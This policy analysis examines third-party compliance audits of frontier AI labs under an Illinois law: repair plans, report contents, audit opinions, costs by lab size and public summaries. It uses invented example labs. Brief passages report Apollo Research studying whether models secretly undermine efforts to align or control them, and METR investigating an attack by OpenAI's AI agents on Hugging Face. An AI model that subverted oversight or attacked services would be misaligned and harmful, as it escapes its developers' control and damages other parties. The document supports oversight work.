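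### Lab A's repair plan

The auditor tells Lab A about the contractor problem on 15 January 2029. Lab A makes its head of security responsible for the whole plan.

| By | What Lab A does | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January | Closes every expired contractor account and searches the logs for any use after expiry | Access lists before and after; the logs |
| 17 January | Starts a daily manual comparison of contractors' end dates with the access list | Dated records of each comparison |
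| 31 January | Confirms the cause | Purchasing records; interviews with purchasing staff |
| 15 March | Makes contractors' access expire automatically | Record of the software change; a test account that loses access on time |
| 15 August | Hands over records of every contractor expiry since 15 March | Removal times in all cases, probably about 67 |

The manual checks should continue during the trial in case the software fails, but they could also hide a failure. If an administrator closes an account that the software missed, the records will show that the contractor lost access on time. The auditor therefore has to check whether the software or a person removed each permission.

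If the software removes access on time in all 67 cases, the auditor can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 4.4%, and can close the finding. A single failure would raise that limit to about 6.9%, and the finding would stay open.

The auditor signs the annual report on 1 March, so Lab A has to publish it by 31 March, more than four months before the retest. Readers would learn that Lab A had contained the problem but not whether the repair worked. They would have to wait for the next annual report to find out, unless Lab A publishes a short update in August.

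### Repeat findings

A fault that returns after a repair suggests that the lab misunderstood the cause or didn't care enough to remove it. The PCAOB's staff treat a criticism as repeated if it appears in two consecutive inspection reports, or if it keeps returning after skipping a report or two. They look at the underlying weakness, even if it was labeled differently before. If Lab A fixed contractors' access but the next audit found that employees kept theirs after changing teams, the auditor should probably call that a repeat finding.

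The staff expect more from a firm each time a problem returns, so a remedy they once accepted may not be enough again. They may consider training and internal messages too weak on their own. Later guidance (PCAOB, 2024) also covers non-technical reasons why problems persist. At a lab, one might be that managers reward employees for fast launches but never for careful checks.

An auditor could raise a repeat finding by one grade, which would shorten the deadline, and publish the number of years it had recurred. An auditor may also need to recheck a closed finding even if nothing new has failed. For example, if Lab A replaced its access software in 2030, the successful retest from 2029 would be little evidence that the new software works.

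### Whether a finding should stop a release

The Illinois Act doesn't forbid a lab from launching a model while a critical finding is open, and the auditor can't block a launch. The lab might not have to tell the state about the finding either, because most kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. FedRAMP is stricter about reporting and expects Class D providers to treat serious exploitable weaknesses as reportable incidents until they have reduced them.

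There is a good argument for stopping some launches. If a lab's filter against biological weapons doesn't work, its next and probably more capable model may have the same gap. Homewood and colleagues include delaying some of a lab's actions among their more ambitious options for compliance reviews. FedRAMP's older rules are a partial precedent. Under them, FedRAMP wouldn't certify a cloud service with unresolved high risks, but this was much milder than a ban because the provider could still sell the service to private customers.

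Stopping a launch can also keep customers on a more dangerous product, if the old model has the faulty filter and the new one has a repaired version. A lab would also argue much harder against a "critical" grade that could block a launch, and an auditor who wanted to keep the client might choose "major" instead. A finding should therefore stop a launch only if it is critical, affects the new model, and has no temporary protection that the auditor has tested.

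The auditor shouldn't make the final decision, because the next audit would then have to judge the auditor's own choice. The executives responsible for the launch have an interest in going ahead. A government official would be more independent, but Illinois gives no official this power. The best choice is probably an independent committee of the lab's board, like the one in the White House accord. The launch would stop automatically when the auditor reported that the conditions applied. The committee could overrule the stop only by giving written reasons, which the auditor would include in the report. This would be a limited check, because even independent directors have duties to shareholders.

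A lab could adopt such a rule by writing it into its safety framework. Illinois law would require the lab to follow it from 2028, but the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which might well be less than a large lab would lose from a week's delay.

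## What the audit report should contain

The Illinois General Assembly listed seven things that an auditor's report must include:

1. A description of whether the lab has "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the Act. This is the verdict, and it covers the lab's other duties under that section as well as its own framework.
2. Any material deviations, with an explanation, the rationale and any recommendations. From these, a reader should learn what went wrong and whether the lab broke the rule by accident or by choice.
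3. A detailed assessment of the lab's internal controls, including whether it has put senior staff in charge and given them enough power. Even a lab with no deviations gets this assessment, which is probably the best guide to its conduct next year.
4. A list of the people who worked on the audit. A reader can check whether the team included a biologist, or someone who used to work at the lab.
5. The auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have.
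6. The methodology and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed. A conclusion based on system logs deserves more trust than one based on the lab's own summaries.
7. The lead auditor's signature, certifying the results. One person then has to answer for the whole report. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that requiring a signature improves audits.

### What the list leaves out

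An auditor could meet all seven requirements without giving the result for any individual protocol. The report only has to include material deviations, so readers might never learn about minor failures or protocols too vague to test.

The auditor also doesn't have to disclose when the lab refused access. A careful reader might notice that the sixth item mentions no interviews, but couldn't tell whether the lab had refused them or the auditor had never asked for them.

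The Act doesn't require the auditor to follow up on the previous year's findings, state the level of assurance, or specify the dates and framework version the audit covered. Labs must publish their risk assessment summaries in a machine-readable format, but this rule doesn't cover audit results, so anyone comparing labs may have to copy the results by hand.

An auditor is free to add all of this. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* advises labs to identify possible auditors before January 2028, and a lab could settle the form of the report at the same time. The six companies in the White House accord have even more freedom, because the commitments that Stan lists include hiring an auditor but not producing a report.

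### The SOC 2 report

Technology companies that store other firms' data often pay an accounting firm to write a SOC 2 report on their controls, in a format that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants designed. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually between three months and a year. Type 2 is the better model for an annual audit of a lab.

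A Type 2 report has four main parts. The first is the auditor's opinion. The second is management's assertion, in which the company states that its description of the system is accurate and that its controls worked. At a lab, this assertion would stop executives from later treating the claims as the auditor's alone. A lab that published an assertion it had no good reason to believe might also break the Illinois rule against misleading statements.

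The third part, the system description, defines what the audit covers. A lab would list its models (including those that only its staff use), the products built on them, and the places where it keeps the weights. Some labs rent computers from a cloud company, and a SOC 2 auditor may exclude such a supplier if the report discloses this. The auditor might then check every lab employee's access to the weights without learning who at the cloud company could reach them.

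The last part is a long table of controls, with the auditor's test of each one and the result. If a test found nothing wrong, the auditor usually writes "No exceptions noted". Many companies add a section with their replies to any exceptions, but the auditor doesn't check those replies.

An auditor can find exceptions and still give a clean opinion if other controls achieved the same purpose. Readers therefore need the table as well as the opinion, but many never see either. Homewood and colleagues note that technology companies advertise that they have met the SOC 2 standard but show the full report only to people who sign a non-disclosure agreement.

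A lab's auditor could copy the layout of a SOC 2 report but would need different criteria. The SOC 2 criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. They would help the auditor assess controls on access to model weights, but they don't address whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

### Four kinds of opinion

Financial and SOC 2 auditors choose between the same four standard opinions. The choice depends on whether the auditor found a material problem or couldn't get enough evidence, and on whether the issue is limited to one area or pervasive, meaning it undermines the whole conclusion. Each opinion could be adapted for Lab A, the invented company.

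| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | How it might read for Lab A |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The auditor has enough evidence and found no material problem | "Lab A complied with Section 10 and its safety framework in all material respects during 2028." |
| Qualified | There is a material problem, or a gap in the evidence, in a limited area | "Except that it removed contractors' access to model weights late, Lab A complied in all material respects." |
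| Adverse | Material problems are pervasive | "Lab A did not comply. It launched five of its six models before testing them, and nobody had the power to stop it." |
| Disclaimer | Gaps in the evidence are pervasive | "Lab A withheld the test records for all six launches. We cannot give an opinion on whether it complied." |

The qualified opinion fits Lab A's finding because the failure was serious but affected only one protocol. Lab A left nearly three in ten contractors' permissions open too long, which would change many readers' view of its security. In the Illinois Act's terms, Lab A substantially complied, with one material deviation.

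A disclaimer fits the Act less well, because the auditor must describe whether the lab complied, and an auditor who says they could not determine this arguably hasn't done so. A lab that caused a disclaimer by withholding records might then lack the audit that the law requires and face a penalty, which would give it a good reason to provide the records.

For listed companies, the audit opinion alone has become rather uninformative. The US Securities and Exchange Commission generally won't accept annual accounts without a clean opinion, so companies correct their accounts until the auditor can give one. Since 2019, auditors of the largest listed companies have also had to describe "critical audit matters", the parts of the audit that required especially difficult judgements. A lab's auditor could usefully do the same.

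A lab can't correct its past conduct the way a company corrects its accounts, so qualified opinions should be fairly common, at least in the first years. If every lab received a clean opinion in 2029, readers could reasonably question how thorough the audits were.

### One verdict or many results

Homewood and colleagues base the result on separate grades for each commitment or control, with a note of any deviations and uncertainty. They treat a published overall result mainly as a middle option.

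Brundage and colleagues put more weight on the overall verdict and don't ask for a grade on every protocol. They want the auditor to state its overall conclusions clearly, with any reservations and the reasoning behind each conclusion. In their example, the auditor states that it agrees with the company that the company's models currently pose a low risk.

The difference comes partly from the purpose of each audit. An auditor can check promises one at a time, but risk depends on how a lab's safeguards work together, so an auditor assessing risk has to judge the safeguards as a whole.

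An annual report should include both a grade for each protocol and an overall opinion. A customer with ten minutes can't weigh 40 separate grades, but a single verdict can hide the most important one. A percentage score would be worse, because it counts every failure equally. Suppose two labs each meet 38 of their 40 protocols. One sent out meeting minutes late and missed a training course, while the other launched a model with no filter against weapons requests and skipped the safety approval. Both would score 95%. The auditor should leave out the score and base the overall opinion on the most serious findings.

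The report should also state the level of assurance behind its verdict. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion for each of their four levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. At AAL-1, the auditors report that they found no evidence in three weeks of testing that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, they confirm that they reproduced the lab's own capability tests and that the lab followed its release procedure. At AAL-3, they can state that the lab carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. A lab could receive the first of these favourable conclusions even if it had carried out a secret training run.

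The two papers agree on much of the rest. Homewood and colleagues suggest explaining the context, methods and caveats so readers are less likely to suspect the lab of picking the best results. Their most detailed option also includes the lab's planned follow-up. Brundage and colleagues want enough detail for another auditor with the same access to repeat the key steps. They would also include the company's objections, where appropriate, so readers can see how the auditor dealt with them.

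A common format would make labs easier to compare. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), proposes reporting principles for developers, outside evaluators, government agencies and independent researchers. The principles are for model evaluations, so they would cover only part of an audit.

### A model report

This outline combines the Illinois requirements with the parts worth borrowing from elsewhere. The first three parts go on the first page.

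| Part | What it contains | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Signed opinion | The lead auditor states whether the lab substantially complied, using one of the four standard opinions. | Required by Illinois; the four opinions have precedent in accounting |
| 2. Limits and refusals | The auditor lists what the audit left out, what the lab refused to show and why. | Precedent in financial audits |
| 3. Assurance and dates | The auditor states the level of assurance and the period covered. | Precedent in accounting; AALs are a proposal |
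| 4. Management's assertion | The lab's executives state in writing that the lab complied, or where it didn't. | Precedent in SOC 2 |
| 5. Systems covered | The lab describes its models, products, computing sites and suppliers. | Precedent in SOC 2 |
| 6. Changes to the framework | The auditor lists every commitment that the lab weakened or dropped during the year. | Proposal |
| 7. Results by protocol | A table gives the criterion, test, result and rating for each protocol. | Precedent in SOC 2 |
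| 8. Material deviations | The auditor explains each one, with its rationale, severity and repair date, and makes recommendations. | Required by Illinois, except severity and repair date |
| 9. Internal controls | The auditor assesses the lab's controls and the authority of the people in charge. | Required by Illinois |
| 10. Safety claims | The auditor judges separately whether the lab's evidence supports its main claims. | Proposal |
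| 11. Earlier findings | A list shows which past findings the lab has repaired, and which are late or have returned. | Precedent in audits of US federal grants |
| 12. The lab's response | The lab may dispute a finding, and the auditor replies. | Precedent in SOC 2 for the lab's response |
| 13. Methods and evidence | The auditor explains the tests, the samples and the hardest judgements. | Required by Illinois, except the hardest judgements |
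| 14. Auditors and conflicts | The auditor names the team, discloses conflicts and lists all fees from the lab. | Required by Illinois, except fees |
| 15. Expiry conditions | The auditor names the changes that would make a conclusion out of date. | Proposal |

The eleventh part should cover what the lab has done about each finding from the previous audit, so that the lab can't quietly drop one. This borrows from a US rule for organisations that spend at least $1 million of federal grant money in a year. These organisations generally need a special audit, for which they must account for what they have done about each earlier finding, and the auditor checks that account.

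Part 10 goes beyond a compliance audit. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly proposes public reports in which evaluators working inside a lab verify or falsify its safety claims. Apollo focuses on whether models might secretly undermine their developers, but an auditor could use the same approach to check a claim about biological weapons.

For part 15, Brundage and colleagues suggest stating which model version, safety settings and means of access each conclusion applies to. If Lab A replaced its filter in April, readers of a report signed in March would know which results to stop relying on.

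### A specimen entry

Most entries in part 7 can be short, such as "Biological tests before launch. Examined all six launches. Met: six of six." A failure needs more explanation. Lab A's late removals might appear like this in a report dated 1 March 2029:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Protocol | Lab A removes expired access to model weights. |
| Criterion | Removal within 24 hours of expiry. The auditor set a maximum failure rate of 5%, which required a random sample of 59 cases with none late. |
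| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2028 |
| Evidence | Personnel records, contractors' agreements, project end dates, access logs and notes from Lab A's ticket system |
| Test | The auditor compared expiry and removal times for 59 of 1,400 expired permissions, then for all 160 that belonged to contractors. |
| Result | **Not met.** Lab A was late in 3 of the 59 cases. Among contractors it was late in 46 of 160 (29%), once by 71 days. |
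| Severity | Major. Former contractors could open the weights, but a separate control, which the auditor tested, blocks large downloads. The logs show no use after expiry. |
| Cause | The access system doesn't read the spreadsheet in which the purchasing department keeps contractors' end dates. |
| Recommendation | Make access expire automatically when a contract ends. |
| Lab A's response | Lab A accepts the cause. It objects that 46 late removals are only 3.3% of the 1,400, which is below the 5% limit. |
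| Auditor's reply | The auditor has not checked most of the other 1,240 permissions, so the total may be higher. |
| Status | Lab A closed the expired accounts on 16 January. Automatic expiry is due on 15 March, and records for the retest on 15 August. |
| Earlier findings | None, because this is Lab A's first audit. |

Lab A's objection sounds reasonable, so the reply matters. A failure rate below 5% would mean fewer than 70 late removals in 1,400. With 46 already known, the auditor would have to rule out 24 or more among the other 1,240, a rate of about 1.9%. Using the same formula as for the first sample, that would take

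ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 24/1,240) ≈ 153.3

or 154 randomly chosen cases, none of them late. The original 59 fall well short, even before removing the contractors among them.

Even if Lab A passed that test, the entry should show the contractors separately, since a company-wide average would hide the group with the problem. The rating should also stay at "not met", because a later sample can't cancel the first.

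### Why limits and refusals belong on the first page

Suppose a lab has 40 protocols but lets its auditor examine only 30, and the auditor finds that the lab met 28 of them. A headline of "28 out of 30" gives a success rate of 93%, but the rate across all 40 could be anywhere from 70%, if the lab met none of the other ten, to 95%, if it met them all. The auditor can't assume the ten resemble the rest, because the lab chose which ones to withhold.

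Most people will hear only the sentence that a journalist or the lab's press office takes from the report's first page. If the ten missing protocols appear only on page 60, that sentence will probably leave them out. American financial auditors already have to put their opinion first and the basis for it immediately after. According to Brundage and colleagues, the AEF-1 standard for AI evaluators also covers limits on access and on what an evaluator may publish.

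A current dispute at OpenAI shows how much scope can matter. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced on 16 November that six Apollo staff would spend four months working inside OpenAI. They would look at training, evaluations and internal use to study whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal such an attempt. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said OpenAI's wider programme for outside assessors was much more restrictive than the company had promised.

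By early December, Apollo was complaining too. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering only "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding.

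The pilot isn't a compliance audit, and outsiders can't easily tell which side is right about the agreed scope. But if Apollo Research reports that it found no sign of subversion, readers will need to know whether it examined all four areas or a small part of one. They may well find out, because OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, a right Apollo calls "meta-transparency". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sensibly sets out, before a six-week pilot, what its staff plan to assess, what they expect to publish and the conditions they will work under.

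An auditor should secure the same right in the contract, because labs have tried to control what outsiders publish. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), summarising a Reuters investigation, describes negotiations over editorial restrictions that lasted until October. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts as protecting confidential information.

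The first page should separate ordinary limits on the audit from refusals by the lab. If the auditor could read some files only on the lab's premises, or ran out of time to test a minor protocol, a short note is enough. For a refusal, the auditor should state what they asked for, what reason the lab gave and which conclusions are weaker as a result. On Lab A's first page, the auditor would also have to state that the opinion doesn't cover whether the lab's safeguards were "adequate", because Lab A never defined the word.

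Under the international standard ISA 705, a financial auditor who is refused evidence first asks management to lift the restriction and, if it won't, tells the board. If the evidence is still missing, the auditor may have to qualify the opinion, disclaim it or resign. The auditor reports the gap without presuming that the withheld accounts are false. Brundage and colleagues recommend a slightly stricter approach, in which the refusal counts against the company. If a lab's auditor rates a protocol "not met" because of a refusal, the entry should add "access refused" so that readers don't mistake it for a failure the auditor observed.

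The lab will decide what to redact before publication, so the auditor should keep technical secrets off the first page. Illinois allows redactions only where they are necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. A lab would find it hard to justify redacting a sentence like "Lab A refused to show us its test records" on any of these grounds.

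## What an audit costs and how the cost varies with lab size

No lab or auditor appears to have published the price of a full annual audit, and there doesn't seem to be an official estimate. The best guide is a rough estimate by Brundage and colleagues, made "with very high uncertainty". They suggest $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at AAL-1, the lightest of their four levels, and $1 million or more at AAL-2. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. They give no breakdown of these figures.

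Recent projects inside labs offer a rough check. If the six people from Apollo Research work full time at OpenAI for four months, that is about 500 working days, or $1.5 million at an invented rate of $3,000 a day. METR's 11-week study of AI research at Anthropic took about 140 working days, or roughly $410,000 at the same rate. Both projects are much narrower than an audit of a whole safety framework. They also don't establish a market price, since METR doesn't accept payment for such work.

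### What drives the auditor's fee

An auditor mostly charges for time, so the fee depends on how much there is to check and how hard it is to check.

The cost of an audit depends heavily on the number of releases, because the auditor has to examine every one. A lab that launches 30 models a year needs about five times as much of this work as a lab that launches six. More protocols also add criteria to agree on and test. The size of the workforce affects the cost less, because an auditor can often rely on a random sample. A sample of 59 cases with no errors supports the same conclusion whether the lab has 1,400 access permissions or 140,000.

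A higher level of assurance costs more. Suppose an auditor needs half an hour to read each of Lab A's free-form notes about expired access. Checking 59 cases, enough to show that the failure rate is below 5%, takes just under four days and costs about $11,000. Showing that the rate is below 1% requires 299 cases and costs about $56,000. If a computer could compare the records, the auditor might check all 1,400 in a day or two. Homewood and colleagues similarly warn that a review will take longer if the relevant information is scattered across several departments.

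Security rules add time too. Auditors who must read sensitive files on the lab's premises, with limits on their notes, may have to travel and reread the same file. A rule in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI could also slow the work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. An auditor under the same rule would have to wait for the lab's lawyers or look for more evidence.

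Few firms have all the necessary skills, so a lab may need several. Anthropic is working with METR, the biosecurity specialists SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is talking to others. Homewood and colleagues expect higher set-up costs when a lab must contract with several firms. They suggest hiring a Big Four firm that already has subcontractors or knows how to find and manage them.

A shortage of auditors could push up the daily rate. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that the Act's rules on competence and independence will probably shrink the pool of candidates significantly in the short term. Illinois state representative Daniel Didech was more optimistic, saying in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. But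 Homewood and colleagues note that the large firms might consider the market too small and the risk to their reputations too great.

### Costs outside the fee

Staff time could easily cost a lab more than the auditor. Senior managers negotiate the terms, engineers answer questions, and lawyers decide which documents the auditor may see and supervise access to them. Homewood and colleagues suggest several ways to save time, such as appointing one person to deal with the auditor, involving lawyers early and running an internal review first. An internal review also costs money, but it may find a missing record before an outside team charging $3,000 per person per day has to wait for it.

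Much of the preparation for an Illinois audit overlaps with work labs already have to do. Latham & Watkins says the framework and reporting duties in California, New York and Illinois are similar enough for labs to adapt their existing compliance programmes with modest changes. A lab can also adapt the security rules it already uses for outside testers.

The auditor may also need a lot of computing power. METR recently investigated an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has also promised Apollo the tools and computing power for its tests. An audit contract should specify the amount of computing power in advance, because a lab that could cut off free access halfway through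 would have some control over what the auditor found.

Brundage and colleagues expect audits to become cheaper over time because of automation and because the cost of setting up the first audit can be spread over later ones. But they say auditors may need to spend more on computing power as the stakes rise, which could cancel out the savings.

Finally, the Illinois General Assembly requires each large frontier developer to pay the state its "pro rata share" of the cost of administering the Act, as estimated by the state's emergency management agency, plus any shortfall from earlier years. The duty starts in January 2027, a year before the audits. This money doesn't pay for the auditor, and the Act sets no amount or upper limit.

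The Act also doesn't specify how to calculate a pro rata share. Suppose administration cost $2 million a year and only two labs qualified, one with revenue of $600 million and the other with $40 billion. If they split the bill equally, each would pay $1 million. If they split it by revenue, the smaller lab would pay about $30,000 and the larger one $1.97 million. The EU also charges the largest online platforms for supervising them under the Digital Services Act, but it caps each company's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide annual net income.

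Each lab's share of the cost may fall as more companies qualify. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed the Act's computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful now. The number of labs sharing the cost will grow more slowly, because one lab can own many models and some developers will stay below the revenue threshold.

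### What companies pay for other audits

Financial audits provide the best evidence on how costs vary with size. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that listed companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue in 2004, while companies worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents. The smaller companies therefore paid nearly nine times as much relative to their revenue, though their total bills were lower.

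In 2025, the same office found that listed companies' audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost their exemption from having an auditor examine their internal financial controls. A lab's first safety audit will probably add more to its costs, because the auditor can't build on an existing annual audit in the same way.

Many American studies of financial audits find that fees rise by about 0.5% for each 1% increase in the client's size, an elasticity of around 0.5. At that rate, a client four times as large pays about twice as much. These studies usually measure size by a company's assets, so they are only a rough guide to how a lab's bill would vary with its revenue.

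SOC 2 audits are much cheaper. Companies that sell compliance services commonly quote tens of thousands of dollars for a Type 2 report, and sometimes more than $100,000 for a complex business, though these are sales estimates, not survey data. A SOC 2 auditor doesn't need to hire biologists or try to break a model's safeguards. The EU's audits of online platforms would be a closer comparison, but the Digital Services Act doesn't require platforms to publish what they pay.

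### Lab A and Lab B

Lab A, the invented company with revenue of $600 million, needs 400 auditor-days. Lab B, another invented company, has revenue of $40 billion and needs 2,000. The days might divide up like this:

| Work | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing criteria, arranging access and writing the report | 130 days | 300 days |
| Examining releases, at 20 days each | 120 days (six releases) | 600 days (30 releases) |
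| Specialist testing of models and safeguards | 70 days | 700 days |
| Checking other protocols | 80 days | 400 days |
| **Total** | **400 days** | **2,000 days** |

At $3,000 a day, Lab A pays $1.2 million, or 0.2% of its revenue, while Lab B pays $6 million, or 0.015%. Lab A's fee is close to the estimate from Brundage and colleagues for AAL-2. Lab B's fee is about what they expect for higher levels, but a large company could spend as much on an AAL-2 audit because it has more to check.

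Lab B has about 67 times the revenue of Lab A but pays only five times as much. The elasticity is

ln(5) / ln(66.7) ≈ 0.38

This is somewhat lower than the usual estimate for financial audits. With an elasticity of 0.5, Lab B would pay about $9.8 million, only 0.024% of its revenue. Lab B's audit would have to cost $80 million for both labs to pay the same share of revenue.

Other assumptions change the bills considerably:

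| Assumption | Lab A pays | Lab B pays | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $1.2 million (0.2%) | $6 million (0.015%) | 0.38 |
| Auditors charge $5,000 a day | $2 million (0.33%) | $10 million (0.025%) | 0.38 |
| Lab A's poor records double its auditor-days | $2.4 million (0.4%) | $6 million (0.015%) | 0.22 |
| Lab B's complexity doubles its auditor-days | $1.2 million (0.2%) | $12 million (0.03%) | 0.55 |
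| Original figures, plus staff time and computing power | $3.2 million (0.53%) | $14.4 million (0.036%) | 0.36 |

The last row assumes that each auditor-day takes up one day of a lab employee's time, which costs $4,000, and that each audit uses $400,000 of computing power. Under these assumptions, the auditor's fee is less than half of each lab's total.

In every row, Lab A pays a much larger share of its revenue than Lab B, but even its highest bill is about 0.5% of its revenue, which is unlikely to threaten a company that can afford to train a frontier model. Staff time may be a bigger problem. If Lab A has only ten people working on safety, and they supply most of the 400 staff days, the audit could take up nearly a fifth of their working year.

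### Making audits affordable for smaller labs

Homewood and colleagues warn that some costs stay the same however narrow the review is, so smaller companies may not have the budget or management time for one. Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance, argues that if audits are too expensive for smaller developers, oversight will have gaps across the market. Illinois deals with this by exempting labs with revenue of $500 million or less.

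The exemption is simple, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A well-funded lab could train a very powerful model and owe no audit because it hadn't started selling anything. Costs also jump at the threshold. If Lab A's revenue grew from $499 million to $501 million, the following year it would have to pay $1.2 million for an audit. Latham & Watkins advises companies near the threshold to start preparing well before they cross it.

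The compliance audit in the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would cover companies with revenue above $50 million that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. For a company that only just qualified, a $1.2 million audit would equal 2.4% of revenue but less than 0.4% of average yearly spending on AI, which is probably a better guide to what the company can afford. A test like this would cover more of the well-funded labs that have little revenue.

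A regulator could also let smaller labs have less thorough audits. At AAL-1, Lab A might pay as little as $300,000, or 0.05% of its revenue. But an AAL-1 audit is too shallow to show whether staff follow the written procedures. A small lab's stolen model weights may be as dangerous as a large lab's, and thieves would have good reason to target the lab with the weakest checks.

Reducing the work on low-risk protocols only would be safer. Suppose half of Lab A's 400 auditor-days go on releases, weapons filters and access to model weights. The auditor could do that work every year and spread the other 200 days over three years. Lab A would then need about 267 days a year, at a cost of $800,000, but a fault in a low-risk protocol could go unnoticed for up to three years. In Illinois, the auditor would still have to do some work on every protocol each year, because the Act requires an annual judgement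 on the whole of Section 10.

If other states start requiring audits, labs could save money by using one audit for all of them. Suppose three states each required a 400-day audit of Lab A, and 300 of those days went to work common to all three audits. Three separate audits would cost $3.6 million. A single auditor could do the shared work once and spend 100 days on each state's own rules, which would cost $1.8 million. Illinois already accepts this principle for equivalent federal audits. But one careless auditor could mislead all three states, so the states should share the cost of rechecking part of the work.

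A levy based on revenue could also pay for audits. If Labs A and B paid for both of their audits this way, Lab A would contribute about $106,000 and Lab B about $7.1 million. This would remove most of the burden on Lab A, and the auditor would no longer depend on the lab for its fee. But Lab B would be subsidising a competitor, and Lab A would have less reason to keep tidy records if it didn't pay for the extra auditor-days. To address this, the levy could cover a standard number of days, with each lab paying for any extra work caused by its own poor records.

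### When it is cheaper to skip the audit

The Illinois General Assembly capped the fine for skipping an audit at $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. If the fine were the only penalty, Lab A would save $200,000 by skipping its first audit, and more if it counted staff time. Skipping the second could cost it $3 million, which is more than it would pay the auditor. Lab B would save at least $5 million in the first year and $3 million each year after by skipping its audits.

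The fines might be higher than this, because a lab without an audit also has no audit report to publish, and failing to publish a required document is itself a violation. If a court counted the two failures separately, the maximum would be $4 million in the first year and $6 million in later years. Lab A would then have a clear financial reason to comply from the start, while Lab B would still save money by skipping the audit in the first year and break even on the fee after that. A court could, however, impose much less than the maximum.

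A lab couldn't secretly skip its audit, because it has to send the report to the Attorney General. The lawsuit over a skipped audit would be public and could worry customers and investors, so few large labs are likely to refuse an audit just to save the fee. A lab that expects a terrible report has a stronger motive to refuse, because it might prefer a fine and a few days of bad publicity to a signed account of its failures.

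Lawmakers could remove the saving from skipping an audit by setting the maximum penalty at several times the audit's cost, or at a percentage of revenue. The EU can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue for breaking the Digital Services Act. The same cap would be $36 million for a company with Lab A's revenue and $2.4 billion for one with Lab B's.

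## Whether public summaries hold labs to account

Because the Illinois fines are small for a large lab, the Act depends heavily on what people outside the lab do with the published results.

### What Illinois labs must publish

Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, a lab must publish a "high-level summary of the audit findings" and a redacted copy of the report on its website. It may redact information only for reasons the Act allows, such as protecting trade secrets or public safety. For each redaction, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the redacted information. It must keep the full report for as long as it has a frontier model deployed, plus five years.

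Law firms differ on what state officials receive. Cooley writes that the lab provides "the audit report" to the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, write that it sends the redacted copy. The enrolled text requires only the redacted copy, and officials who ask for access to the report also get it "with redactions". The Illinois General Assembly anticipated that officials might obtain an unredacted copy, since it exempted any such copy from freedom of information requests, but the Act gives them no right to demand one. The Attorney General might get one through the courts after suing a lab, but would first need some other reason to sue.

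The EU has stricter rules on redactions than Illinois. Under Article 42 of the Digital Services Act, a platform may remove confidential passages from its published audit report, but it must send the complete report to the European Commission and its national regulator, along with its reasons for the removals. In Illinois, the lab chooses what to redact, and the state's Act doesn't assign anyone to check the redactions.

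The lab also publishes the summary, and the auditor doesn't have to write or approve it. The main protection is the ban on materially false or misleading statements about compliance. Suppose Lab A announces, "Independent auditors confirmed that Lab A substantially complied with its safety framework, and found no misuse of its model weights." Both claims are true, but a reader wouldn't learn that 46 contractors' permissions stayed open too long. The Attorney General could argue that the omission was misleading. Lab A would answer that it had published the report on the same page.

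### How publication could change a lab's conduct

For public summaries to hold a lab to account, someone outside the lab has to find the results, understand them and compare them with other labs' results or last year's. That person also needs a way to penalize the lab for a bad result. The lab's managers have to expect all this early enough to change what they do.

| Reader | What they could do | What they need to know |
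|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Choose another lab, or demand a repair in the contract | Results they can compare between labs |
| Insurers | Charge more or refuse cover | How serious the failures were, over several years |
| Investors | Question the directors or sell their shares | Which failures could lead to lawsuits or lost sales |
| The lab's staff | Press managers for a repair, or report a false account | Enough detail to recognise the events |
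| Journalists | Publicise the failure | The worst finding, in plain words |
| The Attorney General | Sue the lab | A specific breach, with dates and evidence |

Some of these readers have less power than the table suggests. There are only about five frontier labs, and a customer that has built its software around one model may find it hard to switch. Private citizens can't sue under the Act, but it doesn't affect their other legal remedies, so a customer could still cite an audit report in a contract dispute.

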